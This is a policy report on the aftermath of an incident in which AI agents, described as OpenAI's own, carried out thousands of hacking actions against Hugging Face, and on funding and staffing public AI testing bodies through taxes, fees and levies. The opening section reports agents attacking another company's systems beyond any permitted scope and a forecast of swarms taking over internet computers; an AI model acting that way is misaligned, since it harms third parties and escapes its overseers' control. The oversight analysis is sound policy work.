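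The public learned the scale of the attack only gradually. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said the following week that the agents were its own, calling the incident "unprecedented" (Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026)). On 29 July Hugging Face described two agents and more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July (Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026)). OpenAI had by then published only seven bullet points (Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026)). In August the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*), so the public count had been too low by a factor of several hundred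 for more than a month.

Amodei admits that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and cost little. But he argues that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it depends on how fast AI improves. He also points out that milder incidents of the same kind have already happened at other companies, including his own.

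Companies and governments then took these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI tightens the security of its test environment | Company's own decision |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if passed |
| July | AI company employees ask the US government to support tools for slowing development | Request |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Voluntary |
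| Mid-September | Senator Kennedy plans to seek quick passage of a "kill switch" bill | Binding if passed |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment, with no public rules on when to use it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary, no penalties |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model and a 14-day wait before using new ones in research | Voluntary |

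The attack didn't cause all of these. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the House bill names the attack as an example. The attack was also one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. It is much less closely connected to the US–China channel, since the two governments had broader reasons to want one.

Nothing in the table had put a binding limit on an AI developer by early December. The US government did use its legal powers elsewhere, placing temporary export controls on one model and tightening limits on China's access to chips, but neither measure set safety rules for developers in general. The companies' own conduct changed most, and they can reverse those changes.

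Much of the response drew on ideas developed earlier, as Kingdon would have expected. Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended shutdown switches and back-channels in March. The House bill appeared a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, which suggests that its sponsors were building on earlier work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, safeguards that the company already used on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Its plan includes closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central team for handling incidents.

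Congress also had plenty of AI bills, so its members' disagreements and Trump's opposition are more likely reasons that it passed none. The incident also met few of the conditions in the Chatham House paper. One American company's agents had attacked another company, so the harm didn't fall equally on the major powers. Most of the harm was also invisible to the public, which made the incident more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez spill.

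Five months may be too soon to judge, though. Congress took about 17 months to pass its oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the Dodd-Frank Act came 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. At that pace, an AI law prompted by the July attack would pass between December 2027 and May 2028. Trump will still be able to veto it then, and the attack will have long been out of the headlines.

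## The money and staff that public testing bodies have now

No US law makes AI developers cooperate with government testing, so the government depends on their goodwill to find out what their models can do. A small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does the testing. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the money. Unlike both of them, the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to make developers cooperate.

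| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £60 million (about $80 million), before an increase announced in October | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Some of the 93 AI posts at its parent body | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140 planned, in all roles |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |
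| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Can require access by law |

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The 2026 spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research but allowed no more than $10 million of it for CAISI.

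DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the new money would raise the budget by two-thirds, to £100 million a year.

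The EU's staff figure is the hardest to compare with the others because it includes lawyers, economists and administrators, many of whom do no testing. The European Commission announced the figure in 2024. The office's powers come from the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

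All three bodies are far smaller than the companies they test. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development, 500 times CAISSI's budget. A tester doesn't need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Lobbying is a better comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million on it from July to September 2026, enough to fund CAISSI for nine months.

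### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then forced Burns out days later. Claims Journal reported that Chris Fall took over. At the time, the Defense Department and Anthropic were fighting two lawsuits over whether the department could label the company a supply-chain risk. Whether or not that dispute led to Burns's removal, anyone thinking of leaving a company for the centre could see that jobs there offered little security.

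The centre was expanding its testing. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had let it test their models before release, and both renegotiated their agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

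Developers often give the testers a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed. A normal version might refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the testers would then learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. The agreements also allow tests on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Ordinary customers do not get this much access, but no law requires developers to keep providing it.

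Fall resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News published the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Both former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the centre, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. The evidence that the public reports have ended is firmer, because anyone can check whether one has appeared.

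Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre could get a larger budget and tell the president more about frontier AI but publish no reports, which would leave everyone else less informed.

The centre's role in the voluntary accord of 29 September is also unclear. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but as of early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were keeping their promises.

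### The House bill and the 2027 budget

CAISSI exists because successive administrations have wanted it to, and a commerce secretary could close it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give it a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. As introduced, it would:

- keep all testing of developers' models voluntary, and give the director no power to make or enforce rules;
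- let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, but require a developer's consent before releasing information it had supplied;
- bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer;
- authorise $20 million a year;
- expire after five years.

The bill would do more to protect the centre from abolition than to protect its independent judgment. It sets no fixed term for the director and doesn't limit the reasons for dismissal, so a repeat of what happened in April 2026 would still be legal.

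Republican Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the right amount was, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both supported a higher figure. Obernolte has also put the centre into his broader draft with Lori Trahan, which would override state AI laws. If the centre's supporters rely on that disputed draft, their widely popular measure could stall with it.

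An authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from a separate appropriations bill. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". That aim has little to do with whether a model can help build a weapon, and a later administration could replace those values with its own.

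With the extra money, NIST also aims for the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the centre would publish four or five a year. Eight reports would cover an average of fewer than two models from each of the five American developers, even if none covered Chinese models. The centre stopped publishing in the summer, so it would have to resume to reach even four or five.

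Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary funding usually keeps agencies near the previous year's level, so CAISSI probably began the year with about the same budget it had before the Hugging Face attack.

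Any increase will also have to compete with the rest of NIST for money. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026. The administration wants CAISSI to test for biological threats, among others, but its request would have cut NIST's work on biotechnology by about a third.

### Why specialists are hard to hire

At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, said that the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what even the median AI specialist earns in industry. NIST plans to pay well under $250,000. Its budget request includes 34 new posts, of which 21 would pay $143,913, ten would pay $169,279, and three are for administrative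 staff.

Hiring is also slow. In its request, NIST budgets only three-quarters of the new posts' full salaries for the first year, because the posts will take time to fill. That delay would be routine for most laboratories, but it matters more for a team testing AI, because a whole generation of models might be released and replaced in the same period.

Some of the work requires a security clearance because CAISI's agreements cover classified testing. A clearance can take many months, and an applicant with offers from two companies may not wait that long. Clearances are also normally open only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

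Apart from salary, conflict-of-interest rules can make it harder for CAISI to hire people from AI developers and use their expertise. US criminal law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. A recruit from an AI developer may therefore have to sell shares worth far more than a government salary, or avoid work that affects the shares' value. Ethics rules also normally keep officials off matters involving a former employer for a year. If testing were split evenly among the five developers, a recruit from one of them could still do four-fifths of it during that year, but not the fifth they know best.

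These rules have a good purpose, because a tester who owned shares in a developer would lose money by reporting a dangerous flaw in its best model and could gain by reporting one in a rival's.

### Routes around the pay scale

One way governments attract specialists whom the ordinary system can't is to offer special pay. The House bill as introduced would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, at salaries up to the vice-president's, which is a little under $300,000. Paying all 15 $290,000 instead of NIST's $169,279 would cost an extra $1.8 million or so a year, or about 9 per cent of the $20 million budget.

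That is cheap, but it may not be enough, because the new limit is only about $40,000 above the ceiling that the America First Policy Institute describes. If each expert cost $1 million a year to hire, 15 of them would use up three-quarters of a $20 million budget but only 15 per cent of the $100 million that Obernolte wanted. Raising only the budget or only the pay limit would therefore achieve less than raising both. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew that amendment too. A Senate bill, S. 3952, has a section on expanding the authority to hire such experts.

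Public testing bodies that hire for fixed terms don't have to compete with industry for a researcher's whole career. Kratsios wants people to come for "tours of duty". A researcher might give up high pay for two years out of public spirit or to see how the government works. The drawback is turnover. If everyone stays two years and needs six months to become fully useful, a quarter of the team is always still learning. Staff who expect to return to industry may also hesitate to offend a future employer.

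A foundation or other outside body often pays the specialist in a fellowship, which saves the agency money but gives the funder some influence over who is chosen. The Senate bill has a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows, which suggests that its drafters saw some risk in relying on outsiders.

Specialists on secondment keep a job elsewhere and return to it. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets universities, non-profit organisations and state governments lend staff to a federal agency for two years at a time, and the home institution can go on paying part of the salary. Companies can't use this route, so CAISSI could borrow a professor but not an engineer from Google. The House bill would ask for recommendations on fellowships and on rotations from other agencies and from outside the government.

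Staff seconded from AI developers would bring the most current knowledge but also the worst conflicts of interest. They might test their employer's model too leniently, or learn a rival's secrets while testing the rival's model. An agency could reduce these risks by having secondees build testing tools and leaving the tests to permanent staff.

### What Britain did differently

Britain's AI Security Institute says the government set it up "like a startup in the government". It hired senior people from the companies and laboratories whose work it would judge. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, later its interim director, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

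The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff up to £145,000, including a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. That is about $195,000, which is more than CAISSI's planned posts but below the top of the US federal scales. So the institute did not outbid the industry, but it could also offer researchers priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, early access to unreleased models, and more than £15 million in grants for outside research. Some researchers may value those more than another $50,000.

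Predictable funding also helps. The British institute knew its planned budget four years ahead, whereas CAISSI entered December 2026 without knowing its budget for the year that had begun in October. The British institute's leadership has also changed, and it had two new directors by the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

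According to its parent department, DSIT, the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and signed access agreements with the major developers. Testers in other countries also use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The staff numbers are good evidence that a government can hire specialists when it tries. The number of models tested is weaker evidence that the money bought better testing, because CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations on a much smaller budget. However, CAISI may have evaluated some models several times, and the British budget also pays for research into safeguards.

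Neither count shows how often a test led a developer to change a model or delay its release. The institute says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions, but the companies still make them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Because it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, it has a reason to avoid becoming the regulator they fear.

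### Money without power

CAISI's critics could fairly question what another $90 million would achieve. The centre carried out 40 evaluations on its present budget, and Burns was not removed because of a lack of money. If the White House can keep the results private and a developer can ignore them, a larger staff may only produce more reports that nobody acts on.

This objection holds when developers fix few of the flaws reported to them, because legal power then helps a testing body far more than money does. Suppose a body finds 30 per cent of dangerous flaws and developers fix one in ten of those. Its tests then remove 3 per cent of dangerous flaws. If more money doubled the share found, that would rise to 6 per cent, while a law that got every reported flaw fixed would raise it to 30 per cent. But if developers already fix nine in ten reported flaws, doubling the share found raises the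 total from 27 to 54 per cent, and the law adds only 3 points.

Voluntary testing is weakest when the most is at stake, because it depends on developers to act on the results. They have good reason to fix a flaw that would let criminals misuse a product, since the scandal would hurt their sales, and CAISI's agreements are meant to encourage such improvements. They have much less reason to accept a finding that a model is too dangerous to release at all, because acting on it could mean losing the lead.

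A regulator with legal powers still needs skilled staff. The EU can fine a developer that withholds information, but its officials have to know what to ask for and recognise a misleading answer. A regulator without enough specialists would have to rely on the developer's own tests, or on consultants who also want the developer's business. Building a team like Britain's takes years, so a government that waits for a law before hiring may have powers it can't use.

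It is easier to fund a testing body's staff than to secure its independence, and some kinds of funding reduce that independence. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that Britain's October package included £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources. If the companies give the full amount, they will supply two-thirds of the total. A compulsory charge could raise as much, and the companies could not withdraw it if they disliked a finding.

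## Fees, levies and voluntary funds

A regulator can get money from taxpayers, donors, the companies it oversees or those companies' suppliers. The source affects how much money the regulator receives, how reliably it arrives and who can threaten to withhold it. A user fee is a charge that a regulated firm pays for the regulator's work on its product. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, set by a formula such as a share of revenue or computing spending.

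A fee or a levy would stop free riding among the five developers in the evaluator example, because all of them would have to pay. By itself, it would do little to slow a race, because a company that owes the same amount however recklessly it behaves has no new reason to be careful. The charge would help only by paying for inspectors.

### General taxation

The US Commerce Department's testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute rely mainly on general taxation. The legislature sets the amount and the agency spends it, so no company can threaten to withdraw funding. This suits a public good like safer AI, because everyone benefits and all taxpayers share the cost. Raising the American centre's budget from $10 million to $500 million a year would cost less than $2 a year for each American adult.

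But legislators have to be willing to spend the money, and they often wait for a scare. Britain's October increase for its institute followed months of growing concern about security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Funding approved in response to alarm can be cut when the alarm fades, as pandemic funding was.

Taxation also makes the public pay to inspect products that enrich private companies. A fee puts the cost on those companies, which will probably pass some of it on to their customers.

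### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

The United States has charged drug companies user fees since 1992, when they were waiting more than two years on average for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a new medicine. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the companies agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines.

A company pays once when it applies to sell a drug and then every year for each approved product. In fiscal year 2025 an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million and the annual fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. A formula in the law sets the total to collect by adjusting the previous year's amount for inflation, workload and reserves. The FDA negotiates the programme's goals with the industry every five years, and Congress then has to renew the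 law.

Fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that drug reviews cost in fiscal year 2025, or 77 per cent, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments, FY 2025*. The programme used 5,153 staff-years. The FDA pools the fees, so a company's fee doesn't pay for a particular reviewer's time.

The FDA's annual fees make its income steadier. In 2024 application fees brought in 25 per cent less than expected, but annual fees brought in 6 per cent more, and the total missed its target by only 0.1 per cent. An AI regulator that depended on a fee for each new model would lose income whenever developers slowed down, which would give it a financial reason to oppose pacing. The FDA limits this problem by aiming to collect only a fifth of its fees from applications.

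### Faster reviews and drug safety

Average review times have fallen to less than a year, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. BIO wants Congress to keep the programme, but few people dispute that reviews became much faster. The fees may not have been essential, though. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that reviews sped up as the FDA's staff grew, and that the source of the money mattered little. Taxes could have paid for the same reviewers, but before 1992 Congress had not provided enough money.

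The evidence on safety is mixed. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons about 3.1 per cent of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and about 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is too small to attribute to the fees.

The deadlines may have done more harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA officials disputed some of the data. Still, it is plausible that reviewers rushed to finish on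 time.

Faster approval also helps patients who need the drugs. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years, even if all of that loss was due to the fees.

An AI regulator could charge fees without promising deadlines, though companies would have less reason to accept the fees. Faster reviews might also bring smaller benefits for AI than for drugs. Patients can die waiting for a medicine, whereas delaying a slightly better chatbot usually does much less harm. Delaying a model that finds new medicines would be more like delaying a drug.

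### What drug fees don't protect

Congress wanted the fees to add to public money, so it set minimum amounts that taxpayers must contribute before the FDA can spend the fees. The minimums start from 1997 levels and rise with inflation, but they're now low compared with actual public funding. In 2025 the FDA spent $399 million of public money on drug reviews, against a required $288 million. Its agency-wide appropriation for salaries and expenses was $3.52 billion, against a minimum of $1.59 billion. Congress could have cut that appropriation by more than half without stopping the fees.

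Fees fund a growing share of the FDA's budget. From 2021 to 2026 the agency's total annual budget rose from $6.05 billion to $7.07 billion. Public funding grew by about 2 per cent and fee income by more than 30 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Since fees make up about half the budget, they must have supplied more than nine-tenths of the increase.

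Fees also do not stop an administration from cutting an agency's staff. In 2025 the government eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The FDA's count of staff-years on drug reviews rose that year, but it includes paid leave, so it may hide some of the loss.

Another weak point is that Congress must renew the fees every five years. According to BIO, the FDA will lose its power to collect them if Congress doesn't renew the current law by 30 September 2027. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary opened the latest negotiations by saying he would like lower fees, to help small companies and academics. Researchers at Yale replied that cuts in staff and public money made the fees more necessary, according to RAPS's *Yale experts urge reforming not gutting PDUFA*.

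The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that the FDA has to bargain with the companies it regulates and report to them on how it spends their money. The FDA also meets with the industry much more often than with the public. A single company can't withhold its fees over a decision it dislikes, but the industry as a whole can press for easier terms every five years.

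The FDA can waive the application fee for a small business's first drug, and it exempts many drugs for rare diseases. In 2025 companies paid no fee on about 43 per cent of applications, weighted by the size of the fee. Other companies made up the difference, because the law fixes the total to be collected rather than the fee for each application.

### Charging nuclear plants for their regulator

Since 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recovered most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Current law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding the cost of certain activities such as developing rules for advanced reactors. Congress still approves the budget each year, and the NRC then calculates the fees needed to recover the required amount.

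The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies a little over $300 an hour for work on their own licences and inspections. It divides the remaining costs, such as research and general rules, among its licensees as annual fees. The annual fee for an operating reactor is roughly $5 million.

Hourly charges give a company a reason to submit a complete application, because it pays more if its design takes longer to check. But they are hardest on newcomers. A 50,000-hour review would cost about $15 million. A large utility could recover that from customers, but a start-up would owe it before selling any electricity. In 2024 Congress therefore cut the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants by more than half.

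When companies leave an industry, those that remain have to cover more of the regulator's shared costs. Suppose the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has $500 million in costs that don't depend on the number of reactors. With 104 reactors, as in 2012, each reactor's share would be $4.8 million. With 94, as in 2025, it would be $5.3 million, even if the reactors had become no harder to inspect. Congress has limited the annual fee to its 2015 level plus inflation, so many closures could leave the NRC short of money.

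A fee on AI developers would have an extreme form of this problem. If five developers shared a $500 million bill equally and one left the business, each of the others would owe $125 million instead of $100 million. The regulator would also have reason to worry about the survival of companies it might need to punish.

### The European fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, tries to match each company's charge to its size and ability to pay. The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their owners for the cost. It calculates the charges and spends the money itself. Each company's share depends on its number of users but cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income from the previous year.

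The cap lowers the fees of companies that make little or no profit. Suppose supervision costs €50 million and five companies have equal numbers of users, so each would owe €10 million. One makes a loss and pays nothing. Another makes a profit of €10 billion, so its fee is capped at €5 million. If their profits are high enough, the other three have to cover the remaining €45 million, paying €15 million each. Meta and TikTok complained that the method unfairly burdened profitable firms, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025).

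In September 2025 they won their case, but on narrower grounds. The EU's General Court found that the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, when the law required a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The court annulled the decisions, which set the fees for 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025)).

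The court found nothing wrong with the companies' obligation to pay and kept the fees in force while the Commission corrected its method. The Commission had up to 12 months from the date the judgments became final, so the deadline fell in late November 2026 if nobody appealed. The Commission called the change a "formal correction", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

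Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, less than three hours' worth of its 2023 profit. It still went to court, which suggests that even a tiny AI levy would face lawsuits. A legislature could reduce that risk by defining in the law itself what it is charging for and how to measure it.

A profit-based cap would work especially badly for AI. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year while building some of the most capable models. Under the European formula, it would pay nothing, and profitable rivals such as Google would pay for its supervision.

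### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have also given money voluntarily. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies. The fund pays outside researchers, for example to write tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund totals $12 million. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025. That left at most $2.8 million, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects. The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in 2025.

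Even if the four companies had given the whole $12 million without help from the philanthropies, each would have paid an average of $1.5 million a year over two years. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The fund wasn't short of applicants. More than 100 proposals competed for the 11 grants in the second round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, though not all the unsuccessful ones deserved money.

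Free riding is likely to keep donations to a voluntary fund small, because most of the benefit goes to the donor's rivals and the public. Donating may also improve a donor's reputation, but much of that improvement comes from being on the list of donors at all, so the donor has little reason to give more than a small amount.

The donor list fits the theory too. Amazon and Meta have seats on the Forum's board but aren't listed among the fund's supporters. They joined the Forum after the fund began, though, which could explain their absence. They may also prefer to pay for safety research in their own laboratories, where they control the work and keep the staff.

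### Larger gifts, mostly of computing

Some voluntary contributions announced in 2026 are far larger. Nvidia promised British safety researchers computing capacity worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies promised Britain's biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits and access to models, not cash.

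The private rewards Olson described can explain these gifts without assuming that the donors are generous. The donors gain goodwill with a government, and researchers learn to use their products. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports concern that Nvidia's contribution will make Britain more dependent on American technology.

Gifts of computing may also cost the donor less than their stated value. If a company spends 50p to supply computing that it sells for £1, a £200 million gift costs it £100 million, or less if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. Recipients can't use computing credits to pay salaries, and paying salaries is the main difficulty for public testing bodies.

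Governments can get donors to pool money by contributing themselves. Britain's Alignment Project uses public and private money to study how to make AI systems follow human intentions. Its funding reached £27 million and it chose its first 60 projects, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. This funding is about three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, but still small compared with the developers' budgets.

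Companies find it easier to pay for checks on their own models. Six are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company can't free ride on its rivals' audits, because without its own auditor it has no audit to show customers. But the arrangement gives nobody a reason to pay for tests and research that every developer could use.

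### Fees on AI developers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has proposed a regulator that "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it", citing the FDA as a model. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes an independent agency that would issue three kinds of licence: for developers training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and for businesses building an application on a licensed model.

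The proposal doesn't set the fees or say how to divide them among the three groups. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^17 operations a second, so the second licence would cover many universities and small firms as well as giant data centres. Thousands of businesses might need the third. An equal fee for every licence would be trivial for Google but could ruin a small application developer.

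The agency could instead collect most of the money from the largest developers. If five developers each released four major models a year, a $500 million budget would come to $25 million per model, nearly six times the FDA's application fee. A start-up that had just crossed the training threshold could struggle to pay that, so the law would need waivers like those for small drug companies.

An AI regulator would also need annual fees like the FDA's, since inspectors have to monitor models during training and after release. A regulator that charged only for approvals might neglect work that brought in no money. American drug fees originally paid only for reviewing drugs, not for monitoring their effects once patients were taking them. The General Accounting Office found that the FDA had moved resources away from its other work to meet the fee programme's spending requirements.

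### A charge on computing power

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, formerly of the US Office of Management and Budget, proposes charging the companies that supply computing power instead of AI developers. The money would fund a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. Thomas models it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

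The organisation would set its own budget, subject to the agency's approval. It would then collect an assessment from computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum assessment as a percentage of computing spending. The minimum is meant to prevent a hostile government from underfunding the organisation, and the maximum to limit the organisation's growth.

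Thomas gives two main reasons for charging providers. First, foreign companies and people who run freely downloadable models would contribute whenever they used American data centres, even if they never applied for a licence. Second, no single AI developer would supply enough of the money to have much influence over the organisation.

Thomas doesn't estimate the total cost, but he uses pay of about $1 million a year as a benchmark for skilled AI engineers. Suppose the organisation hired 300 of them and spent another $200 million on computing. The yearly budget would be:

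300 × $1 million + $200 million = $500 million

The $200 million is an assumption. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI paid for. The organisation could afford 500 investigations of that size every year, although some tests of future models may need far more computing.

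The sum leaves out lawyers, offices and administrators. At the FDA, pay accounts for about 71 per cent of spending from drug fees. If pay made up the same share of costs other than computing here, the budget would be about $620 million.

There is no agreed figure for all AI computing spending. In their results for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast 2026 capital spending of about $200 billion, $175–185 billion and $115–135 billion respectively. These forecasts total $505 billion, using the midpoints of the ranges. Much of this is for AI data centres, but the total also includes Amazon's warehouses and other equipment, and it leaves out Microsoft and many smaller providers. The table shows the charge needed to raise $500 million from this base and from two narrower ones.

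| Yearly spending charged | Size | Charge needed for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending forecast by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta for 2026 | $505 billion | 0.1 per cent |
| Hypothetical market for AI computing in American data centres | $100 billion | 0.5 per cent |
| OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 | $5 billion | 10 per cent |

On either of the first two bases, the charge is too small to drive much business abroad. A start-up that rented $1 million of computing would pay $1,000 to $5,000. A broad base helps because raising the same total from one developer would be a serious burden on it.

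A broad base also means that people who create little of the danger have to pay. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would help pay for tests of whether frontier models can attack power grids. At these rates the unfairness is small, and the hospital would benefit from the tests too.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as computing spending. Google, Meta and SpaceX run AI on chips they own, so they may not buy much computing. If the law charged only sales, a start-up renting $50 million of computing would pay $50,000 at a rate of 0.1 per cent, while a large company using $50 billion of its own equipment would pay nothing. At the same rate, the large company should pay $50 million, but to charge it, the law would have to put a value on computing that nobody sold. A missing definition caused considerable trouble in the European case.

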